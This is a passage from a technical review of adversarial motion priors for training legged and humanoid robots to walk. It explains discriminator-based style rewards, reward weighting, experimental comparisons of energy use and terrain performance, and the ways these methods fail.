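$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right].$$

This pushes the discriminator's output, $D$, towards 1 for the expert and 0 for the policy. The policy receives $-\log(1 - D)$ as its reward, so its reward is higher when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The method is adversarial because an improvement in either network makes the other's task harder. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the procedure as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, with a bonus for random actions. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

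A recording of a dog shows how its legs moved but contains no actions, since a dog doesn't send joint targets to PD controllers. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) removed the need for actions by comparing transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states $(s, s')$. For a policy that runs at 30 Hz, a transition lasts 33 milliseconds.

AMP, which Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed for animated characters, combines this kind of imitation with a separate task reward:

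$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}$$

The task reward can be an ordinary velocity-tracking term. The style reward comes from the discriminator and does not depend on the command, so nobody has to label the clips with speeds or choose which clip the robot should imitate.

### Retargeting the recordings

A dog's recorded movement has to be fitted to the robot's body before a program can compare the two. Escontrela and colleagues applied AMP to the Unitree A1 using recordings of a German Shepherd, which gave the positions of points on the dog's body over time. They converted these positions into robot poses with inverse kinematics, which finds the joint angles that put each foot in a given place. If both segments of a leg are 0.2 m long and the foot should be 0.3 m from the hip, the angle between the segments must be about 97 degrees. They then calculated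 joint and body velocities from the differences between successive frames. A joint that moves 0.03 radians in a thirtieth of a second has a speed of 0.9 radians per second.

Retargeting preserves the shapes and timing of a motion, but the result may not obey physics. Suppose a dog's hips are 0.6 m high and the robot's are 0.3 m, and a program halves all distances while keeping the timing. A dog that leaves the ground for 0.1 seconds rises about 1.2 cm. The robot would have to rise 0.6 cm and land after the same 0.1 seconds, which is possible only if gravity is half as strong. The rhythm is also too slow for the smaller body, because at the same Froude number, legs half as long should step about 1.4 times as often. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a character may be unable to reproduce recorded transitions exactly, but found that the discriminator still provided a useful reward.

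Data from the same robot avoid this mismatch. In *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues trained a quadruped with wheels on its legs without animal recordings. They took walking from an existing policy and ducking from trajectory optimisation, in which a program computes a feasible movement in advance. For sitting down, they reversed a recording of the robot standing up. Such data can make a robot move as it did under another controller, but not more naturally.

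### What the discriminator receives

A program first reduces each state to a list of features, written $\Phi(s)$, and the discriminator compares only those. Peng and colleagues use

- the linear and turning velocity of the body
- the angle of every joint
- the speed of every joint
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body.

The list excludes the character's location and compass heading, so walking north scores the same as walking east. It also excludes the command and anything else specific to the task.

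The network receives joint speeds even though two successive poses already determine them. When Peng and colleagues left out the velocity features, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground instead. A likely reason is that successive poses are nearly identical. A joint turning at 3 radians per second moves only 0.1 radian in a thirtieth of a second, and the network would have to detect that small difference between two larger numbers.

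The features also determine which faults can affect the style reward. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Vollenweider and colleagues include motor torques or contact forces, which most recordings could not supply, so a violent landing lowers the style reward only if it shows up in the positions or velocities. Vollenweider and colleagues include the body's height and the direction of gravity, so on their robot an unusual tilt can count as bad style even if every joint is in a recorded position.

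### Training towards +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors. The discriminator's output is no longer limited to the range from 0 to 1. It learns to output +1 for reference transitions and −1 for those of the policy by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[(D - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D + 1)^2\right] + \frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\lVert \nabla_{\Phi} D \rVert^2\right].$$

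They made this change because the usual logarithmic loss passes the discriminator's output through a curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so when the discriminator is confident, better and worse attempts by the policy get almost the same score.

What the squared errors lead to is easiest to see without the last term. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be how common a transition is in the reference motion and $p_\pi$ how common it is in the policy's motion. The best possible output for that transition is then

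$$D = \frac{p_{\text{ref}} - p_\pi}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_\pi}.$$

The output is 1 for a transition that occurs only in the reference data, −1 for one that only the policy produces, and 0 for one that is equally common in both. A policy that imitated the data perfectly would therefore score 0 on every transition, not 1.

The last term is the gradient penalty, whose weight $w_{\text{gp}}$ is 10 in both Peng et al. and Escontrela et al. It penalises a discriminator whose output changes steeply around the reference samples. Suppose the reference hip swings at 2 radians per second and the robot's at 1.5. Without the penalty, a discriminator can separate them with a score that rises steadily with speed, so 2.5 radians per second scores even better than 2. The policy overshoots, the discriminator learns the opposite slope, and the policy slows down again. With the penalty, the score levels off at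 the recorded speed, so the policy gains little by exceeding it.

The penalty adds 1.25 to the discriminator's loss when the slope at the reference samples is 0.5, but only 0.05 when the slope is 0.1. For comparison, a discriminator that outputs 0 for everything has a loss of 2. Peng and colleagues tested their method with individual parts removed and found that this penalty was the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movements had visible flaws.

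The right value of $w_{\text{gp}}$ depends on how the program scales the features, just as a reward weight depends on units. Joint angles in degrees instead of radians would make the same slope about 57 times smaller and its penalty more than 3,000 times smaller, unless the program normalises its inputs. (The gradient penalty that *DAMP* applies to its policy is a separate device.)

### From score to reward

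The style reward in AMP is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left[0,\ 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right].$$

It is 1 at $D = 1$, 0.75 at $D = 0$ and 0 at $D = -1$ or below. Substituting the best possible $D$ gives a simpler expression:

$$r_{\text{style}} = 1 - \left(\frac{p_\pi}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_\pi}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the policy's share of a transition's occurrences. If the policy makes a movement more often than it appears in the recordings, the policy's share rises and the reward for that movement falls. Recorded movements that the policy rarely makes receive the highest reward. Perfect imitation receives 0.75 per step, but a useless discriminator that always outputs 0 gives every movement the same reward, so an engineer cannot judge motion quality from the style reward alone.

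Other work converts the score differently. Vollenweider and colleagues use a logarithmic formula equivalent to $\log(1 + e^D)$.

| Where the transition occurs | Best $D$ | Style reward, Peng and colleagues | Style reward, Vollenweider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the reference | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Three times as often in the reference | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
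| Three times as often in the policy's motion | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Only in the policy's motion | −1 | 0 | 0.31 |

With the logarithmic formula, motion that the discriminator classifies with certainty as the policy's own still receives about a quarter of the reward given at $D = 1$. The reward also has no upper limit, so its weight is harder to compare with that of a task reward between 0 and 1.

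The squared formula gives strong guidance to a policy early in training, unlike the exponential kernel for velocity tracking. Raising $D$ from −1 to −0.9 adds 0.0975 to the style reward, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.0025. Below $D = -1$, however, the reward is flat because the formula clips it to zero.

*DAMP* trains its discriminator towards +½ and −½ and gives the style reward as $\max(0,\, 1 - D/4)$. As printed, this formula would give a higher reward to motion that looks less like the reference. It is probably missing a square and a target value, so copying it without checking the code is risky.

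### One round of training

The discriminator and the policy learn together. In the set-up of Escontrela and colleagues, a round goes as follows.

1. The 5,280 simulated robots each take 24 steps with the current policy, which gives 126,720 transitions.
2. The program runs each transition through the discriminator, converts the score into a style reward and adds the task reward, both multiplied by their weights.
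3. The discriminator trains on a mixture of policy transitions and reference transitions.
4. PPO updates the policy and the critic with the combined reward.

Training took 4 billion steps, or roughly 31,600 rounds, and 16 hours on one GPU. After training, the robot needs only the policy, not the discriminator or the recordings. In contrast, a tracking policy like that of Liao and colleagues receives joint positions and speeds from the reference motion as long as it runs.

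The German Shepherd recordings last 4.5 seconds, or about 135 frames at the policy's rate of 30 Hz, so in each round the policy generates almost a thousand transitions for every recorded one. Each training batch therefore reuses the same few recorded movements many times.

The style reward also changes during training, unlike a hand-written term. A movement that earns 0.7 in one round may earn 0.4 later, once the discriminator has learned to recognise it as the robot's. Early on, a crude difference such as a sagging body may be enough to tell the robot from the dog, and subtler differences matter only after the policy has corrected it. The average reward can therefore fall while the robot improves, which makes its curve hard to interpret.

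A discriminator trained only on the newest transitions could stop recognising older faults. Peng and colleagues therefore sample from a replay buffer, a store of 100,000 transitions. Their characters produce 4,096 transitions per round, so the buffer holds about the last 24 rounds.

### Starting in the middle of a movement

Both AMP and motion tracking usually begin training episodes from poses in the recordings, a technique called reference state initialisation. *DeepMimic* uses a backflip to explain why this helps. A character that always starts from standing must learn to jump well before it can discover that being upside down in the air leads to reward. Until it can land, jumping lowers its total reward. If some episodes begin in mid-air, the character can practise landing before it has learned to jump.

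The same applies to a canter, a fast gait with a moment when all four feet are off the ground. The program picks a random frame from the recording and starts the simulated robot with that frame's joint angles and velocities. Some robots therefore start in mid-air, at a speed an untrained policy could not reach. This probably also helps AMP, because starting near the reference gives the discriminator harder comparisons from the first round.

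Episodes also end early if anything but a foot touches the ground, except in tasks such as rolling or getting up. Tracking methods can apply a stricter rule and end an episode when the robot strays too far from the pose it should be in at that moment. AMP doesn't set a pose for each moment, so it can't apply this rule. As a result, when Peng and colleagues trained a character on a single front flip, it shuffled forwards to avoid falling and never flipped.

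*AMP* also compares its method with *DeepMimic*'s tracking on 20 single clips, without any task reward. The table gives the average distance between the character's joints and those in the clip, after the two motions are aligned in time.

| Movement | Motion tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Human walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Human run | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Human side flip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Human front flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |
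| Dog trot | 1.9 cm | 2.6 cm |
| Dog canter | 2.6 cm | 3.4 cm |

Tracking matched the recorded motion more closely than the adversarial prior in 18 of the 20 cases and generally learned faster. It is the better choice for a dance routine, which has to follow one sequence accurately. For the dog's trot and canter, the differences are under a centimetre, which hardly matters for a robot that has to depart from the recording anyway to follow commands.

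### How much style is worth

Escontrela and colleagues set the weights to 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. If the score falls from $D = 1$ to $D = 0$, the style reward falls by 0.25 and the combined reward by $0.65 \times 0.25 = 0.1625$. To compensate, the task reward must rise by $0.1625/0.35$, or 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the task reward consisted only of their velocity kernel, $\exp(-e)$, eliminating a speed error of 0.62 m/s would produce that rise.

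Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, so the same fall in score reduces the combined reward by 0.125, and a rise of 0.25 in the task reward offsets it. But their kernel, $\exp(-0.25e^2)$, is so wide that a change of 0.25 corresponds to a speed error of 1.07 m/s. The weights alone therefore do not show how closely a policy will follow its commands.

These weights also explain why a style reward can prevent the exploits that appear with a task reward alone, such as the simulated A1 moving by vibrating its feet. With weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, a robot that followed every command perfectly but had a discriminator score of −1 would earn 0.35. A robot that moved exactly like the dog but earned no task reward would get $0.65 \times 0.75$, or 0.49, and one that moved like the dog while following every command perfectly would get 0.84. As long as the discriminator detects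 the vibration, accurate tracking can't make up for the lost style reward.

The style reward also makes standing still less rewarding relative to walking. Suppose that the task reward gives linear velocity twice the weight of turning, as is common, and the command is 0.5 m/s straight ahead. A motionless robot earns 74% of the maximum task reward. If the recordings contain only movement and the discriminator scores standing at −1, the robot earns about 31% of the combined task and style reward for good walking. If the robot also has to stand still on command, the recordings should include standing, because otherwise the style reward would discourage it.

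### What the designer still chooses

With AMP, the designer still chooses the motion recordings, the features, the task reward and two weights, of which only the ratio matters. This leaves far fewer numbers to set than a typical hand-written reward, but some of the work shifts to preparing the recordings.

Peng and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects steering. They trained a humanoid with three sets of recordings and gave it target speeds from 1 to 5 m/s. The task return is 1 for perfect performance.

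| Recordings | Length | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 0.63 |

A single policy trained on the mixed recordings walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s, although nobody had specified when to change gait. A policy trained only on walking data never ran and could not reach the higher speeds, while one trained only on running data could not slow down enough. A motion prior allows speeds and combinations that no single clip contains, but the recordings still limit what the robot can do. Since body velocity is one of the features, a speed far outside the recordings can itself count as bad style.

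The task reward can conflict with the style reward, and Vollenweider and colleagues found it hard to write task rewards for highly dynamic movements without causing such conflicts. They also warn that if the task does not require a particular movement, the policy may alternate between two states. A discriminator that receives only two consecutive states at a time would classify each transition as plausible.

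Many designers also keep regularisation terms. Escontrela and colleagues used only velocity tracking and the style reward, but Vollenweider and colleagues added penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. *DAMP*, which trains the 1.2 m tall humanoid Noetix N2, lists 14 hand-written terms alongside its style reward, including an air-time reward with a weight of 3 and a collision penalty with a weight of 50. Some of these terms cover things the recordings cannot show, such as contact forces. Others overlap with what a motion prior should learn, such as a default pose for the arms.

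A motion prior gives engineers less direct control over small faults than hand-written reward terms do. If a robot lifts its feet too little, an engineer using hand-written terms can raise the weight or target of a clearance term. With a motion prior, the engineer has to find different recordings, change the features, rebalance the style and task rewards, or add a clearance term anyway. Zhang, Kang and colleagues cite this indirect control as a reason for building *HuMBLE* on motion tracking instead.

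## Motion priors compared with hand-tuned terms in experiments

Escontrela and colleagues directly compared three rewards by training a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped with each. All three rewarded the robot for following a commanded speed and turning rate. The first added AMP's style reward, learned from the German Shepherd recordings, in which the dog paces, trots, canters and turns on the spot. The second added 13 hand-written style terms, and the third added nothing. Commanded forward speeds in training ranged from −1 to 2 m/s.

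The table gives the average speed each policy reached in simulation and its cost of transport.

| Commanded speed | Speed, AMP | Speed, hand-tuned | Speed, no style reward | Cost of transport, AMP | Cost of transport, hand-tuned | Cost of transport, no style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
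| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The AMP policy used the least energy at all four commanded speeds, between 21% and 32% less per metre than the hand-tuned policy. (The paper's text gives the hand-tuned policy's highest cost of transport as 1.65, but its table lists no value above 1.54.) The AMP policy always moved slower than commanded, while the hand-tuned policy always moved slightly faster. Both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 m/s.

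The reward weights may explain how a motion prior could make a robot too slow. If the task reward were only the velocity kernel, an error of 0.09 m/s would lower the combined reward by 0.03. Raising the discriminator's score from 0 to 0.1 would offset that loss, so a slightly more dog-like gait can make up for a small speed error.

Of the three policies, the one with no style reward tracked speed best, but it moved by vibrating its feet. For a robot of about 12 kg, that policy's cost of transport corresponds to roughly 700 watts at the lowest speed and 980 watts at the highest, compared with 45 and 200 watts for the AMP policy. Shaking the legs evidently takes a lot of power even when the robot hardly moves.

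### How far the energy result reaches

The AMP policy's slower walking does not explain its lower energy use. At every speed measured, its cost of transport was at most 1.12, while the hand-tuned policy's was at least 1.37.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Escontrela and colleagues took the hand-tuned reward from Rudin and colleagues, who designed theirs mainly for the much heavier ANYmal. Their version shares nine terms with Isaac Lab's reward for ANYmal, eight of them with the same weights. One of those eight is the torque term, which Isaac Lab weights 20 times more heavily for the A1. If each of the A1's twelve joints exerts 5 newton-metres, the baseline's penalty on squared torques is 0.003, compared with a maximum tracking reward of 1.5. The baseline also has no term for mechanical power, which cost of transport measures. It therefore did little to discourage the robot from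 using more energy than it needed.

Other hand-written rewards seem to produce gaits that use much less energy. Under Fu and colleagues' energy-based reward, the A1's trot had a cost of transport of about 0.35, if their energy figures are in joules, although their way of counting braking lowers this figure. Margolis and Agrawal count braking as Escontrela and colleagues do, and their trot on the similarly sized Go1 took 24 watts at 1 m/s. Escontrela and colleagues' AMP policy needed about 130 watts at 1.1 m/s. The simulations and motor settings differed, so the exact gap means little, but the results make it doubtful that AMP would produce a more efficient gait than a hand-written reward tuned for low energy use on the same robot.

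The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a few seconds of dog recordings replaced 13 reward terms and gave a better result than one standard set of weights, which apparently received little adjustment for the robot. That is useful to an engineer who has recordings and does not want to tune weights. The paper does not report how long either approach took to set up, although saving setup time is the main argument for motion priors.

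### From pace to canter on the real robot

The AMP policy changed gait with speed, pacing at a commanded 0.8 m/s and trotting at 1.7 m/s. When the command jumped from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot switched from a pace to a canter. Its cost of transport was fairly steady while it paced. During the canter, the cost of transport rose sharply each time the hind legs pushed off and dropped while the robot was in the air.

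Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use partly to these gait changes, since animals also change gait to save energy, but they did not test this. Their energy table stops at 1.6 m/s, below the commanded speed that produced the canter, and they did not make the robot keep pacing at 2 m/s to compare the energy use. A simpler explanation is that the robot learned from the recordings which gait to use at each speed. The recordings contain the same gaits, and the discriminator's data include body speed. If the dog paced at low speeds and cantered at high ones, the discriminator would score a slow canter as bad style regardless of its energy use.

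Even so, getting several gaits from one policy is an advantage, because Fu and colleagues had to train separate experts to add a fast gait to their policy.

On the physical A1, the AMP policy followed forward speeds and turning rates that varied as a sine wave, and steered through a route with sharp turns. The recordings do not show the dog moving at these speeds, so the policy had to adapt what it had learned. The paper does not report how many times the robot fell or how many runs succeeded, and it does not compare the robot's measured energy use under the AMP and hand-tuned policies.

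The transfer is still informative because the variations listed for the training simulation do not include motor delay, which would have made vibration less effective. The list covers friction, body mass, PD gains and random pushes. The style reward probably kept the policy away from the behaviour that the simulator modelled worst by keeping it close to the dog's movements. The hand-tuned policy apparently also ran the sine-wave test on the real robot, so this benefit is not specific to a learned style reward.

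### Adding a prior to a humanoid's reward

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, from September 2026, tests more cleanly what a motion prior adds. The robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, and every version keeps the same 14 hand-written terms. The style reward is based on 127 clips of people walking, about 14 minutes in total, and has a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for everything else.

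The paper is mainly about its curriculum, which combines a temporary tilt in gravity with some reward terms that fade out as the tilt does. The researchers trained policies with and without the curriculum, and with and without AMP, three times each. The table shows the results for forward commands in simulation. A robot counts as stuck if it makes no progress during an episode.

| Training | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Stuck |
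|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written terms only | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| With curriculum | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| With AMP | 0.498 | 0.256 | 16.0% |
| With AMP and curriculum | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.6% |

AMP alone lowered the cost of transport by about 12%, but it more than doubled the speed error and left the robot stuck in one episode out of six. The AMP policies accelerated more gradually and averaged 0.86 to 1.00 m/s, compared with about 1.23 m/s for the others. Walking speed affects cost of transport, so the researchers compared episodes with similar actual speeds. Without this matching, the saving from AMP was 8%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the three training runs. The figures also exclude episodes in which the robot barely moved, which makes AMP alone look better than it was.

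AMP and the curriculum together saved 18.7%, and in all three runs the combined saving was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers call this only suggestive, because three runs are too few to establish it. The curriculum also cut the share of stuck episodes from 16% to under 5%, which may matter more in practice. One of the curriculum's temporary terms rewards the robot for moving in the commanded direction at almost any reasonable speed, which may have discouraged it from standing still.

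The team then measured the cost of transport on a real G1.

| Direction | Hand-written terms only | With AMP | With curriculum | With AMP and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 1.2 m/s | 0.581 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.436 |
| Backward, 0.8 m/s | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.622 | 0.499 |
| Sideways, 0.8 m/s | 0.587 | 0.489 | 0.585 | 0.406 |

In all six possible comparisons, the policy with AMP used less energy, by 10% to 31%. This is the hardware evidence that the A1 experiment lacked, but each figure comes from only one trained policy and two to six crossings of a test course. The figures cover only steady walking, so a slow start does not affect them. The team had to estimate the distance from the robot's joint angles and motion sensor. In simulation, that method recovered between 91% and 100% of the true distance. An error of that size could explain the 10% difference in forward walking, but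 not the larger differences.

The prior shifted positive work from the knees to the hips and ankles. Of the total for these three joints, the knees' share fell from 31% to 17%, close to the 14 to 17% typical of people. The hips' share rose, and the ankles' share rose from 5% to 11%, still far below the human 40 to 50%. One reason for the difference from people may be that the human figures include energy returned by tendons, which the G1 does not have. Without information about motor power, the discriminator can make a robot's movement humanlike but not its energy use.

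As with the A1, the hand-written reward barely penalized energy use. At 1 m/s the baseline's motors would produce about 180 watts, for which the energy term deducts 0.004 from a maximum tracking reward of 2. In a separate experiment on forward walking without AMP, the researchers temporarily added a penalty on positive motor power with 25 times the weight of the energy term. It lowered the cost of transport by 6% at 1 m/s and 9% at 2 m/s, so a better energy term might achieve part of what AMP did. However, the penalty also needed a reward for moving in the commanded direction. When the researchers combined the penalty with tilted gravity but left out that reward, some policies pushed the robot along with one leg.

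### Effects on rough terrain

Better movement could also make a robot more reliable on difficult ground. *DAMP* tests this on the Noetix N2, a 33 kg humanoid that walks without cameras. The method combines AMP with a denoising module, which learns to infer quantities such as friction and terrain height from the history of sensor readings. The table shows the average difficulty level that each version reached in simulation. HIM is an earlier method that the team trained with the same motion prior.

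| Version | Uses AMP | Stairs | Slopes | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | 5.76 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Without AMP | No | 4.74 | 4.89 | 4.32 |
| HIM | Yes | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.33 |
| Without denoising | Yes | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.78 |

Removing AMP lowered the level the robot reached by about one on stairs and slopes and by one and a half on rough ground. Removing the denoising module lowered it by at least two on every terrain. A good estimate of the ground and the robot's own motion evidently helped more than the motion prior did. HIM, which used AMP, did no better than the version without AMP.

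On the real robot, the researchers ran 20 trials for each terrain and difficulty level. The version without AMP oscillated, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together on the hardest ground. They also report that training without AMP was slower, more sensitive to the reward weights and needed longer tuning. Reduced tuning is the benefit an engineer would most like to see measured, but the paper doesn't give the hours or number of runs.

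*PRIOR* found no such effect on terrain performance, but it uses a gait generator instead of a discriminator. The generator blends recorded gait cycles according to the commanded speed, and the robot is rewarded for staying near the result. The researchers chose this method partly because they consider adversarial training unstable, but they did not run AMP for comparison. Their simulated humanoid, which has depth cameras, crossed all the test terrains with or without the reference gait. The average difficulty level was 5.75 with it and 5.77 without.

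According to the team, the version without a reference gait often relied on unstable or rapidly oscillating movements. They cite its lower total reward, 23.7 against 26.3, as evidence, but the totals are not comparable because the full version can earn extra reward from four terms for following the reference gait. Measuring joint acceleration or motor power would have been more convincing.

The difference between the two results may come from the sensors, though neither paper tests this explanation. A robot that can see a step can plan where to put its foot, while a blind robot depends more on a regular gait that clears obstacles it has not detected.

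### Terms that engineers keep

Recent papers that use motion priors still list hand-written reward terms besides velocity tracking, and nearly as many terms overall as papers without a prior. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list in the table below. It trained a 1.8 m humanoid to sprint, and a lighter version of the robot ran 100 m in 14 seconds.

| Robot | Year | Reference motion | Weight of style | Tracking and speed terms | Other hand-written terms |
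|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 | 2022 | 4.5 s of a dog | 0.65 | 2 | 0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2026 | 127 clips of people walking | 0.1 | 2 | 12 |
| Noetix N2 | 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 2 | 12 |
| Sprinting humanoid | 2026 | 268 s of people standing, turning, walking and running | 0.2 | 3 | 18 |

The G1 count excludes the curriculum's temporary terms. *DAMP* also describes a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground, which does not appear in its list of terms. This reward is meant to make the gait look more natural, as is the motion prior.

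The three humanoid rewards all penalise moving joints too close to their limits, high motor power, joint acceleration, abrupt actions and unwanted contacts. A person's joint limits and muscle power are a poor guide to what a particular motor can withstand. Huang and colleagues report that their robot's hip and knee motors work at about 99% of their torque limits at top speed, and that the robot needs an energy penalty to keep joint power within what the motors can deliver.

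All three rewards also include terms that keep the torso upright and at least some joints near a default pose. These terms overlap with the motion prior, so they may be redundant, or they may correct faults that the discriminator misses. Removing them one at a time while keeping AMP would help distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three papers reports such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Walk in Costume*, which reports hard landings after hand-written foot terms were removed. This supports keeping terms that protect the feet, but it doesn't show whether the posture terms are needed.

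Some reward terms may remain only because they were already in the code. The joint-acceleration penalty has a weight of 0.00000025 in all three humanoid rewards. Isaac Lab uses the same weight for ANYmal, and so does the hand-tuned baseline of Escontrela and colleagues. The three humanoids range from 33 to 70 kg, so separate tuning is unlikely to have produced the same value each time. A long list of terms therefore does not prove that tuning took a long time, and a project that adds AMP may save tuning effort without shortening the list.

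The style weights are also a poor measure of how much the prior contributes to the reward. For the sprinting humanoid, the nominal weights are 0.2 for style and 0.8 for the hand-written terms, but the program seems to multiply only the hand-written terms by the time step of 0.02 seconds. Huang and colleagues say that a robot that stands still when told to walk loses about 0.08 per step in tracking reward, which matches the velocity term's weight of 5 if it is multiplied by both 0.02 and 0.8. The style score has a further coefficient of 0.5, so a typical score of 1.4 for reference motion adds $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.14$ per step. The two main tracking terms, with weights of 5 and 3, can add at most 0.13. On these figures, style counts for about as much as following the command.

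The style reward may also have more influence on the G1 than its nominal weight suggests. The G1's hand-written terms are also multiplied by 0.02, and the paper does not make clear whether the style reward is. If it is not, a perfect style score adds 0.1 per step, while perfect tracking adds only 0.036. That would help to explain why a style reward that is nominally a tenth of the total more than doubled the speed error.

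### Judging whether a gait looks natural

All five papers describe the resulting movement as natural or human-like, but none reports ratings by people who watched the robots. The G1 researchers compare snapshots of their policies and describe bent knees without AMP, and a more upright posture and more natural arm swing with it. They found it hard to tell by eye whether a policy had trained with the curriculum. They knew which policy was which when they made these comparisons.

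Huang and colleagues measure how closely their robot's movement matches the human recordings. They align short stretches of the two and calculate the average difference per frame. Their robot scores 2.7 for walking and 4.6 for running, while a robot that stood still would score 7.0 and 14.3. These scores show that the policy resembles the recordings, which is what the discriminator trained it to do. The paper doesn't report a score for a policy trained with hand-written terms alone.

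Left-right symmetry is a more independent measure, and the evidence on it is mixed. *DAMP* lists asymmetry among the faults of its policy without AMP. On the G1, however, AMP made the robot's posture look more human to the researchers but did not make its steps more even. One foot's average ground contact lasted 85% as long as the other's without AMP and 82% as long with it.

A test with human raters would be inexpensive. People could watch pairs of short videos without knowing how either policy was trained, and choose the gait that looks more natural. The robots in each pair should walk at the same speed, because the AMP policies on the G1 were slower and a slow walk may look calmer regardless of the reward used in training.

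## Where adversarial motion priors fail and how they are repaired

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) can fail because of its motion recordings, its discriminator or a conflict with the task. Such a conflict is probably why adding AMP left a simulated Unitree G1 stuck in one episode out of six.

### Several styles in one set of recordings

Suppose half of the recordings show walking and half show goose-stepping, and the policy learns only to walk. With an optimal discriminator, the AMP formula gives its walking a style reward of 0.56 per step. A policy that matched the recordings' mix of gaits would get 0.75. If style and task each have a weight of 0.5, the lower style reward reduces the combined reward by about 0.1 per step, so always walking has the higher total reward if it earns more than about 0.2 extra task reward per step.

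The policy's first few goose-steps would earn a style reward close to 1, because it hardly ever makes them. But to learn goose-stepping gradually, the policy has to go through movements that resemble neither a goose-step nor its current gait, and these earn little. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this failure, in which the policy reproduces only part of the variety in its data.

Vollenweider and colleagues point out that the policy may also blend the styles, and that ordinary AMP doesn't let an operator choose between them. Their extension, Multi-AMP, gives each style its own discriminator, recordings and store of policy transitions. The policy receives the requested style as an input, and only that style's discriminator scores the movement. The policy receives no style reward for a skill that has no recordings.

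One network, trained with separate discriminators, controlled a wheeled quadruped with 16 joints. The robot learned to walk, to duck under a table, and to stand up on its hind legs, drive around on two wheels and sit down again. Standing up was the hardest skill, so five-sevenths of the 4,096 simulated robots practised it. The network needed about 300 more training rounds than a policy that learned only to stand up, but performed about as well in the end. The experiment did not test a single discriminator trained on the mixed recordings, so it shows that separate discriminators work, but not how much worse a single one would have been.

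The robot learned to stand up from hand-written terms alone. Hand-written terms for sitting down worked in the simulator, but they made the robot fall forward onto stretched front legs, and on the real robot the impact pushed the knee torque above its safety limit. Using a reversed recording of standing up as the reference for sitting down solved this. A reversed movement goes through the same poses with the same accelerations, so apart from friction it needs the same joint torques. Because the front wheels leave the ground at zero speed when the robot stands up, they touch down at zero speed in the reversed recording. The robot then learned to squat on its hind legs before tipping forward, and landed more gently.

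Recent methods differ mainly in how they decide which recordings apply at a given moment. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains a humanoid to avoid thrown balls, and *T-GMP* (2026) trains one to cross varied terrain. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines walking and running with getting up after a fall. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets the program learn which recordings are relevant.

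| Method | Discriminators | What determines the relevant recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Vollenweider and colleagues | One per style | The requested skill |
| *Humanoid Dodgeball* | Four | The direction in which the robot should dodge |
| Lu and colleagues | Two | Body tilt, then commanded speed |
| *T-GMP* | One | The shape of the terrain |
| Mo and colleagues | One, plus a network that adjusts its score | Which movements have worked in similar situations |

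Lu and colleagues needed only three clips, one each of walking, running and getting up. They used two discriminators, one to score the robot when it has fallen over and one to score it when it is upright. The upright discriminator also receives the commanded speed as a fraction of the maximum. At 20% of maximum speed, 80% of this discriminator's reference samples come from the walking clip and 20% from the running clip. At 50%, the two clips contribute equally, so the policy could still blend the two gaits or use only the easier one.

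The real G1 got up from its front and from its back, then walked and ran under a single policy. The team gives no success rates and no comparison with a single discriminator. They say the switch happens at a tilt of about 37 degrees, but their formula, $\lvert g_z + 1 \rvert > 0.6$, corresponds to about 66 degrees, because $g_z$ is minus the cosine of the tilt. Between those angles, the two versions would compare the robot with different recordings.

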